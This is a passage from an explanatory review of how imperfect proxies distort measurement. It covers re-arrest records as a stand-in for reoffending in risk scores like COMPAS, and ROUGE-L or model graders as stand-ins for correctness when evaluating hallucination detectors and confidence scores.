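A second test compares re-arrest rates at each of the ten score levels, and just 20 hidden re-offenders would be enough. This is a worst case, because all 20 would need to have a score of 8, the level where the two groups' re-arrest rates already differed most. Under a less extreme assumption, which allowed at most one hidden re-offender for every ten White defendants with a recorded re-arrest at the same level, the number needed rose only to 30.

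COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of around 0.69. If 5% of White defendants re-offended without being arrested, the true AUROC for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% did, which would make the two groups' re-offense rates equal, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

Re-offenders who are not re-arrested could also make an unbiased risk score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overestimated the re-arrest risk of White offenders. Of 31,607 White offenders, 13,552 had a recorded re-arrest. If another 1,001 had re-offended without a recorded re-arrest, or 6.9% of all White re-offenders, the score could be equally calibrated for re-offending. Adjusting it to match re-arrests might therefore introduce bias.

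These calculations show that the evidence from re-arrests is fragile, but not that COMPAS was miscalibrated for crime. They also depend on their assumptions, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which recreated the COMPAS analysis, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading. The assumption of no false arrests is questionable, since police sometimes arrest innocent people.

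### Are arrests for violent crime a better measure?

One reply is to count only arrests for violent crimes. Police have less discretion over these arrests than over drug or traffic arrests, and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders whom victims describe in surveys, so recent evaluations of risk scores have often used violent re-arrest as the outcome.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this reply on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender. The table gives the share that led to an arrest:

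| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The reply is partly right. The gaps are small for murder and rape, and for robbery and assault they run in the opposite direction from the gap in drug arrests. But the arrest rates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

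Suppose 40% of defendants in each area go on to commit one simple assault that the police know about. At these arrest rates, about 22% of the Nashville defendants would have a re-arrest on record but only 10% of the Memphis defendants. A score trained on records from both areas would underestimate the risk of re-offending in Memphis.

Arrest rates also differ by type of offence. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a score trained on arrests for violent crimes could make sex offenders look safer than they are. These rates also cover only crimes the police know about, and Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues cite a national survey in which victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

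The sensitivity analysis assumed extra hidden re-offenders among White defendants, which is plausible for drug offences. For robbery and assault, the figures from the 16 states suggest extra hidden re-offenders among Black defendants, although the gap would probably be smaller within a single county such as Broward. A score that predicts re-arrest for any offence combines these errors, so it is hard to say which way the COMPAS result would move.

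*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Butcher and colleagues, 2023) tried to account for crimes missing from arrest records by adding simulated undetected offences to real records. It then examined four risk scores in use at the time. Black people's scores were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than those of White people with similar arrest records. Among people matched on the combined records, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points, though this second range depends on the accuracy of the estimates of undetected crime.

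The choice of outcome remains in dispute. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased because social biases affect the link between arrests and actual re-offending. It also describes a trade-off for designers, because arrests for violent crimes are more meaningful but arrests for any offence provide more data.

### Why more data or a better model would not have helped

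The manufacturer's study of the health algorithm covered about 75 times as many patients as the original one and found the same bias. Similarly, more data on defendants would make the estimated re-arrest rate at each score more precise but would add no information about crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

A model that fits the proxy better can even be worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a developer adds an input to a model that predicts a proxy as accurately as its inputs allow. Let *G* be the resulting reduction in mean squared error on the proxy, which is never negative. Let *C* be the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other inputs. Then:

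$$\text{change in squared error on the true outcome} = G - 2C$$

If the proxy is the true outcome, *C* equals *G* and the error falls by *G*. If the new input moves predictions in the wrong direction, *C* is negative and the error rises. Even when *C* is positive, the error rises if *C* is less than half of *G*.

Including a defendant's neighbourhood in a model trained on arrests can make its predictions of re-offending worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes. They may therefore be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested if they do. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would raise their predicted risk when it should fall. In a test on 25,918 felony cases with simulated re-offending, leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions whenever the simulation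 followed this pattern. It is unknown whether real offending does.

For the health algorithm, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could compare predictions with a measure of illness, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

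## Word overlap with a reference answer

Word overlap can be a poor proxy for correctness, much as medical spending was for illness, even though a computer can calculate it without error. ROUGE, a widely used overlap score, was designed for grading summaries. Researchers later used it to mark answers to factual questions, especially in studies of hallucination detection. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement from a language model. A detector is a score that should be higher for hallucinations than for correct answers, so it works like a reversed confidence score.

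### How ROUGE-L marks an answer

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of scores to replace human graders, who would have needed more than 3,000 hours for a large comparison of summaries. Detection studies usually use the version called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

If the series has *L* words, the reference has *m* words and the model's answer has *n*, then recall is the share of the reference that the answer reproduces, and precision is the share of the answer that comes from the reference. F1 combines the two:

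$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{m} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{n} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

An answer counts as correct if its F1 is above a cut-off, often 0.3. The examples below come from Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, with the scores worked out from the formula:

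| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mark at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 1/12 | 1/1 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | Correct |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0 | Wrong |

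The first answer contains the whole reference but fails because of its other 11 words. The second gives the wrong number and passes because it repeats the word "episodes". The third is a reasonable answer that shares no words with the reference.

The first kind of error is the most common, according to Janiak and colleagues, and the formula explains why. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). This is above 0.3 only if the answer has five words or fewer, so almost any full sentence fails.

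In Lin's own tests, recall had so much weight that precision did not count, so a long summary lost no points for its extra words. Scoring by recall alone would accept the sentence about Jane Austen, but also "It was not written in 1813".

Changing the cut-off does not solve the problem either. At 0.5, a correct answer passes against a one-word reference only if it has at most two words, or three if a score of exactly 0.5 passes. Some wrong answers still pass. In one of Lin's examples, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

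### Why detection studies adopted it

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used the 0.3 rule to test a new detector, semantic entropy. It measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, ignoring differences in wording. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more meanings:

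$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers with meaning *c*. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy counts these as three different answers and comes to 0.94. Semantic entropy combines the first two into one meaning with a probability of 0.9 and comes to 0.33.

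To test whether semantic entropy predicted errors, Kuhn and colleagues had to grade about 8,000 answers on each of two question sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. Grading with ROUGE-L would take almost no effort. It also seemed suitable, because most reference answers were short and the TriviaQA prompts included ten example questions with short answers.

The researchers checked their proxy by marking 200 answers from each set by hand. The 0.3 rule agreed with their marks on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. They also tried stricter rules. On TriviaQA, exact match lowered the model's measured accuracy from 51% to 39%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83. On CoQA, whose answers vary more, exact match lowered that AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67. Semantic entropy beat length-normalised entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, under every rule they tried, although its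 lead on CoQA shrank from 0.014 to 0.002.

Other researchers reported results at several cut-offs. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), for example, uses 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

The 96% agreement was for short answers from OPT, a family of models that had not been trained to chat. Newer chat models often answer in full sentences, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example, so that result is weak evidence of how well the rule works for them.

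In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a word-overlap score, with a cut-off of 0.5, only for short phrases. They found that sentence-length answers always overlapped too little with a short reference, so for those they asked GPT-4 whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing.

### The same detectors under two measures

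Janiak and colleagues tested how much the choice of marking method matters. They gave two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, questions from NQ-Open (3,610 questions from Google searches), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions about Wikipedia passages, asked without the passages). They marked each answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini to compare the answer with the reference. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

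They then calculated the AUROC of six detectors under both sets of marks. Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy use the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The other three use its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while writing. Eigenscore measures how much these states vary between sampled answers, and LogDet measures their spread within one answer. eRank, which the researchers added themselves, estimates how many independent directions the states vary in.

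The table gives averages over the three question sets when the prompt contained no example answers. The last row uses the length of the answer as the detector:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, model grader | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
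| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

In 28 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and question set, AUROC was lower under the model grader than under ROUGE. It was higher in the other eight, seven of which involved Llama. Under ROUGE, the best of the six detectors was eRank for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but under the model grader it was semantic entropy for both.

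Janiak and colleagues' headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original value. They got 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower value. Elsewhere they divide by the higher one, so the same fall in Eigenscore's average for Mistral appears as 24.4% in one table and 19.7% in another.

Both percentages are poor descriptions because chance is 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's score fell from 0.352 to 0.084 above chance, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent ability to rank answers.

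The two measures also gave very different accuracies for the same Mistral answers, 7.8% under ROUGE and 39.0% under the model grader. ROUGE must therefore have marked wrong at least 80% of the answers that the grader marked correct. Janiak and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a gap this large would badly distort calibration results. If Mistral's confidence averaged 39%, the model would look calibrated on average under the grader but overconfident by 31 percentage points under ROUGE.

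### The check against human judgement

The comparison is only useful if the model grader is closer to the truth than ROUGE. To test this, three volunteers judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. In the results below, precision is the share of answers marked wrong that people also judged wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the measure caught:

| Measure | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
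|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Model grader | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

All six figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones. In that sample, both measures marked 67 of the wrong answers as wrong, but ROUGE also marked 100 of the correct ones as wrong, compared with 24 for the model grader. For these counts, the agreement column matches Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Without that correction, ROUGE matched human judgments on 48.5% of the answers, and the model grader matched them on 86.5%.

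*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) contradicts itself about ROUGE's precision. One paragraph describes it as low, which matches the table, but the next describes it as high and adds that ROUGE misses many errors. Both paragraphs in the preprint wrongly described precision as high, and the published version corrected only the first. The figures for AUROC, human agreement and repetition are the same in both versions.

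The sample is also unrepresentative, because Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which ROUGE and the grader conflicted. Even so, the two measures must have agreed on at least 70 of the 200 answers. When they conflict, exactly one matches the human verdict, so 200 conflicts would produce 200 matches, but the counts give 270. The measures conflicted on at least 76 answers, since ROUGE rejected 167 and the grader 91.

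The rates of 48.5% and 86.5% therefore do not describe Mistral's answers in general, and both measures would probably do better on a random sample. But the sampling does not account for ROUGE's strictness, because the accuracies of 7.8% and 39.0% come from the full set of NQ-Open answers.

The model grader also makes mistakes, such as rejecting 24 correct answers, so the AUROCs computed from its grades are better estimates but still unverified.

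### Length and repetition

With ROUGE as the grader, treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong gave an AUROC of 0.934 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, higher than any of the six detectors. With the model grader, the same rule gave 0.634.

Because of the F1 formula, ROUGE marks long answers wrong when the reference is short, whether or not they are true, so a detector can score well by predicting length. Some detectors tracked length closely. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. A feature that affects both a detector's output and the correctness marks can raise AUROC even if the detector has learned nothing about truth.

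A repetition experiment makes the problem easier to see. Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed their length but not their content, and measured AUROC under ROUGE:

| Question set | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
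| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating a correct answer can lower its score enough to make it fail. "Written in 1813" scores 0.50 against the reference "1813", but "Written in 1813. Written in 1813." scores 0.29 and fails.

The paper does not name the detector in this experiment. The detector's starting AUROCs on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity in the main results, but its starting AUROC on SQuAD is 0.842, whereas perplexity's in the main results is 0.516. One of the two SQuAD values may be a mistake. If 0.516 is the wrong one, perplexity's average for Mistral under ROUGE should be about 0.85 instead of 0.737, and its fall under the model grader could be larger than the first table shows.

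Length does carry some information about correctness, since its performance stayed above chance under the model grader. In an experiment that appears only in the published version, Mistral was 70% accurate when the prompt asked for brief answers and 60% accurate when it asked for detailed ones. With the brief prompt, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. With the detailed prompt, the average lengths were almost the same, so length would have been little use as a detector. The researchers are inconsistent about the cause, calling length a contributing cause of hallucination in the main text but denying in an appendix that it is a direct one.

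### When ROUGE does less damage

ROUGE caused less distortion when the prompt included five questions with short answers, because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the references. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was nearly the same under ROUGE (28.1%) and the model grader (29.2%). eRank's AUROC for Llama fell by an average of 0.029, instead of 0.127. In 10 of Llama's 18 combinations of detector and question set, AUROC was higher under the grader than under ROUGE.

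The examples helped less with Mistral. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was still only 20.9% under ROUGE, compared with 35.8% under the grader, and perplexity's average AUROC still fell by 0.142 when the grader replaced ROUGE. The close match between Llama's accuracies also does not prove that the two measures marked the same answers correct, because errors can cancel out.

These prompts also produced more refusals. Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, or 22%. Counting these as hallucinations is questionable, because a model that declines to answer has not asserted anything false. Part of a detector's AUROC could then come from recognising refusals.

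The fixed cut-off causes part of the problem. Janiak and colleagues tested how well the raw scores from ROUGE and four other automated measures separated the answers the model grader accepted from those it rejected. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE did best for both models, with AUROCs of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore, which measures embedding similarity, reached only 0.769 and 0.730. So replacing ROUGE with a more sophisticated similarity score would not necessarily make the marks more accurate.

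### Which detection results survive

High AUROCs are not good evidence of hallucination detection if they come from full-sentence answers marked with a ROUGE threshold of 0.3. Comparisons between detectors are also unreliable in this setting. Eigenscore and eRank no longer outperformed the other detectors under the model grader, and Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE had made their eRank method look more promising than it was.

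The paper's claim that simple length rules can match complex detectors holds for several of the six detectors, but much less well for semantic entropy. The paper tested three such rules, based on the length of one answer, the average length of several answers and the variation in length. When a model graded the answers, semantic entropy beat all three rules in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt. It tied with the best rule in one of the other two and lost by 0.007 in the other.

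The evidence for semantic entropy does not depend on ROUGE alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on sentence-length answers with GPT-4 as the grader, and its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The earlier result on TriviaQA also looks fairly sound, because Kuhn and colleagues checked the marks by hand on the same kind of short answers and found little change under other marking rules.

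These results support the claim that semantic entropy ranks answers by their risk of error better than chance and better than several alternatives, but they do not show that it is calibrated. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample, all the answers have the same meaning and the entropy is zero.

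A more recent paper, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), raises a separate doubt, about the test questions and answers themselves. It compared 22 detection methods on 12 models and found that a simple text-similarity method could score almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks without access to the model's internal states, by exploiting patterns left over from how the benchmarks were built. Once these patterns were controlled for, most established detectors performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the paper's own method, DRIFT, both of which learn from labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal states.

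## When answer length affects both confidence and grade

ROUGE and some confidence scores are both higher for short answers, so they can agree closely even when neither reflects correctness. Length is then a shared bias, meaning that it affects both the confidence score and the proxy's errors. Santilli and colleagues measured how this bias affects the ranking of confidence scores and worked out when grading errors leave that ranking unchanged.

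### Two numbers that fall as an answer gets longer

Sequence probability is the probability that a language model gives to its whole answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the sequence probability is the product of their individual probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L$$

Each factor is below 1, so every extra token lowers the product. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9 and each word is one token. The table compares two correct answers that both contain a one-word reference:

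| Length of answer | Sequence probability | ROUGE-L F1 | Mark at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 0.66 | 0.40 | Correct |
| 12 words | 0.28 | 0.15 | Wrong |

The longer of two equally correct answers gets lower confidence and a worse mark. An AUROC based on these marks would count its low sequence probability as detecting an error, although the answer contains none.

### The experiment

Santilli and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA to four small chat models: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence. The researchers scored the answers with eight confidence measures and seven correctness measures, using several cut-offs for some of the correctness measures.

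To find out which marks to trust, they had four people grade each of 450 answers from the Qwen model, 150 from each question set except SQuAD. The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with those people, and how strongly the marks correlated with answer length across the experiment:

| Correctness measure | Cut-off | Agreement with people (kappa) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
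| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted model grader | none | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

AlignScore is a small model trained to judge whether two texts are consistent, and the prompted grader was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.83 to 0.86). ROUGE-L recall came next. It does not take the length of the answer into account, but a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

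No single cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 worked on both datasets. On TriviaQA, its agreement with people was 0.41 to 0.47 at a cut-off of 0.1 but below 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3.

The human check has two weaknesses. A Qwen model generated all 450 answers, and the prompted grader was also a Qwen model, so it might have favoured them. Any such bias probably matters little, because AlignScore is built on a different model and agreed with the human graders just as well. The human graders were also told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so they would not have caught an error in the reference.

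The grades that agreed best with human judgments had almost no correlation with answer length. Length was therefore a poor indicator of correctness in this experiment, and the strong correlations between length and ROUGE-L F1 must come mostly from grading errors.

The next table gives the correlations for the eight confidence scores, with signs arranged so that a higher score means more confidence:

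| Confidence score | With length | With ROUGE-L marks at 0.3 | With the model grader's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L marks | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on the grader's marks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
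| Semantic entropy, unadjusted | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

(Naive entropy measures how much sampled answers vary without grouping them by meaning. Mean token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token.)

Sequence probability looks like one of the two best confidence scores under ROUGE-L but one of the weaker ones under the model grader. Perplexity looks worse than chance under ROUGE-L, because its confidence tends to rise with answer length while the ROUGE-L grades fall.

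The two probes show that a proxy can also do damage during training. They differ only in the marks they were trained on. The probe trained on ROUGE-L marks seems largely to have learned to recognise short answers. (An appendix describes these marks as ROUGE-L recall, but the charts label them F1, which fits the correlation with length better.) Each probe did best under the measure used to train it, so 0.4 may overstate how well the other probe works. Even so, that probe had a correlation of 0.3 with both AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall, neither of which was used to train it.

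Santilli and colleagues also tested length alone as a confidence score. Its average AUROC was competitive with the other methods under word overlap and embedding similarity, but was the lowest under the model graders. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (2024), attributes the conflicting conclusions of two published studies to this effect. One study used word overlap and the other used a model grader.

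### How independent errors change AUROC

Grading errors do not always change the ranking of confidence scores. Let *A* be a score's true AUROC, *p* the share of answers marked correct that are correct, and *q* the share of answers marked incorrect that are incorrect. Assume that grading errors are independent of confidence within the correct answers and within the incorrect answers.

Measured AUROC is the chance that a random answer marked correct has higher confidence than a random answer marked incorrect. Ignoring ties, there are four cases:

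| Answer marked correct | Answer marked incorrect | Probability of this case | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | Truly wrong | *pq* | *A* |
| Truly correct | Truly correct | *p*(1 − *q*) | 0.5 |
| Truly wrong | Truly wrong | (1 − *p*)*q* | 0.5 |
| Truly wrong | Truly correct | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

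$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(p + q - 1)$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the last factor is 0.7, so a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.7, or 0.71. True values of 0.70 and 0.60 become 0.64 and 0.57. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink, so a researcher would need about twice as many answers to detect them. If *p* + *q* were less than 1, the order would reverse.

The main text of the published paper goes too far in calling measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" when errors are independent. The appendix correctly describes the estimate as biased toward 0.5, so collecting more answers would not bring 0.71 any closer to 0.80. The main text of the preprint claims only that the ranking should stay the same.

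Similar results exist for classifiers trained on faulty labels. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equation of the same form. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing that the classifier with the best AUROC on faulty labels is also the best on clean ones.

The guarantee covers only scores compared on the same answers. Santilli and colleagues describe *p* and *q* as constant properties of the correctness measure, but both also depend on the model's accuracy. The earlier proxy, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.71 for a model that is right half the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it lowers 0.80 to 0.60, because most of the answers the proxy rejects are correct. A score with a true AUROC of 0.70 on the weaker model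 would measure 0.64 and appear better than the score with a true AUROC of 0.80 on the stronger model.

Ielanskyi and colleagues derived a simpler equation for marks that are each flipped with the same probability *r*:

$$\text{measured AUROC} = A(1 - 2r) + r$$

This is the special case in which *p* and *q* both equal 1 − *r*, which requires half the answers to be correct. Their appendix states this assumption, but the models in their question-answering tests were right 54% to 96% of the time. At 90% accuracy, flipping a tenth of the marks would lower 0.80 to 0.65, whereas the simpler equation gives 0.74.

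Proxy errors can distort calibration more easily than AUROC, because calibration depends on the level of accuracy and not just on the order of the answers. Suppose a proxy with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8 marks 40% of answers correct. The true accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. A method with an average confidence of 48% would match the true accuracy but look overconfident by 8 percentage points. A method with an average of 40% would look well calibrated overall but actually be underconfident by 8 points. The second method would wrongly appear better calibrated overall, even if the proxy ranked the two methods' AUROCs correctly.

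### How shared bias reorders the scores

Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 200 of them 4 words long and 200 of them 12 words long. In each group, 100 are correct and contain the one-word reference. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 accepts the 100 short correct answers and rejects everything else, including the 100 long correct ones.

One possible confidence score for these answers gives every short answer the same high confidence and every long answer the same low confidence. Its true AUROC is 0.50 because length is unrelated to correctness here. A second score ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70.

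Under ROUGE-L, the first score ranks the accepted answers above the 200 long rejected ones and ties them with the 100 short rejected ones, so its AUROC is (200 + 50)/300, or 0.83. The second score has a 70% chance of ranking an accepted answer above one of the 200 wrong answers, but a 50% chance against one of the 100 correct answers that ROUGE-L rejected. Its AUROC is (140 + 50)/300, or 0.63, which is 0.20 lower than that of the first score, even though the first score is useless.

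Both confidence scores are compared with the same marks. The grading errors are independent of the second score but not of the first, so the equation predicts the second score's result exactly (*p* is 1 and *q* is 2/3). Studying the grader alone therefore cannot show whether its errors are harmless, because that also depends on the confidence score.

In general, measured AUROC is too high if grading errors tend to favour confident answers and too low if they tend to favour unconfident ones. The published paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any shared bias skews the rankings. The derivation shows only that the size of the distortion depends on the score, so a small bias can leave the order unchanged.

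Ilia and Aziz found that an uncertainty score's AUROC and rank can change greatly when automated marks replace human ones. On trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B, one entropy score ranked last of seven under human marks, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the automated measures that agreed least with people, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 and an average rank of 1.3. Independent marking errors cannot explain this, because on average they never move AUROC further from 0.5. Chance may have contributed, since there were only 100 answers and poor measures often mark very few correct.

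Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors misrepresent the best scores most. Part of this pattern would appear even with independent errors, since a score far above 0.5 can fall further. Better grading helped a great deal. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the truly best score had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 under the automated measures that agreed well with people, and between 1.2 and 6.4 under those that agreed poorly. But measures that agreed with people about equally well could produce different rankings.

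### Averaging graders, or doing without them

Ielanskyi and colleagues found another fault that depends on length. ROUGE-2 and BLEU count matching sequences of words, and widely used versions return zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in their question sets had one or two words, so a perfect answer could score zero.

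They recommend calculating AUROC separately with several model graders, varying the model, the prompt and the random sampling, and averaging the results. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four graders halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. Grading for the whole project cost about $40.

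The halved spread is weak evidence that averaging also reduces bias. The researchers estimated the spread by drawing results at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 gradings, and the average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. If all 14 gradings favoured short answers, the average would too. Averaging AUROCs also does not correct their shift towards 0.5.

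The tasks with exact checks were code completion and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. On COLLIE, only the largest model graders, given a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of confidence scores that correlated with the one from the exact check.

Two other tests replace correctness with something researchers control. In one, a good score should show more uncertainty on questions that have no answer. In the other, researchers shuffle words in a passage, and uncertainty should rise with the share of words they move. These tests avoid disputes about grading, but a score could pass both and still miss confident errors on ordinary questions.

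Ielanskyi and colleagues used the Elo rating from chess to combine the results. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two scores, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. No score was best at everything, and simple ones were often competitive. Adjusting scores for length made them worse on nearly every task except the shuffling test. Elo makes a large set of results easier to read, but it does not correct the grades, so a win due to length bias still counts.

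### When length is real evidence

Answer length does sometimes predict errors. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged the grades from model graders, answer length ranked among the top three scores on 31% of question-answering datasets, well ahead of perplexity. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under model graders. One possible reason is that the prompt in the Santilli study asked for a single brief sentence, which left less variation in length from which to predict errors.

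Where responses vary more, hallucination can be strongly related to length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of a model's responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

This complicates attempts to remove length from the confidence score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracting that prediction from the score. It finds that even scores already adjusted for length, such as perplexity, still depend on it. But if longer answers really are wrong more often, the subtraction also removes useful evidence of errors. Improving the grading is safer, because it stops rewarding confidence scores merely for tracking length and keeps any real connection between length and errors.

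### Rare words, writing style and shared mistakes

Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could have a similar effect. A model tends to give unusual words lower probability, and a correct answer that uses them is less likely to overlap with the reference. Grading by word overlap would then mark some correct, low-confidence answers as wrong, which would inflate the AUROC of any score based on word probabilities.

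Model graders are less sensitive to length, but they may respond to vocabulary or writing style. Santilli and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this could distort results when confidence scores come from asking a model to state its confidence in words, as in the earlier example of a grader that was lenient towards assertive wording.

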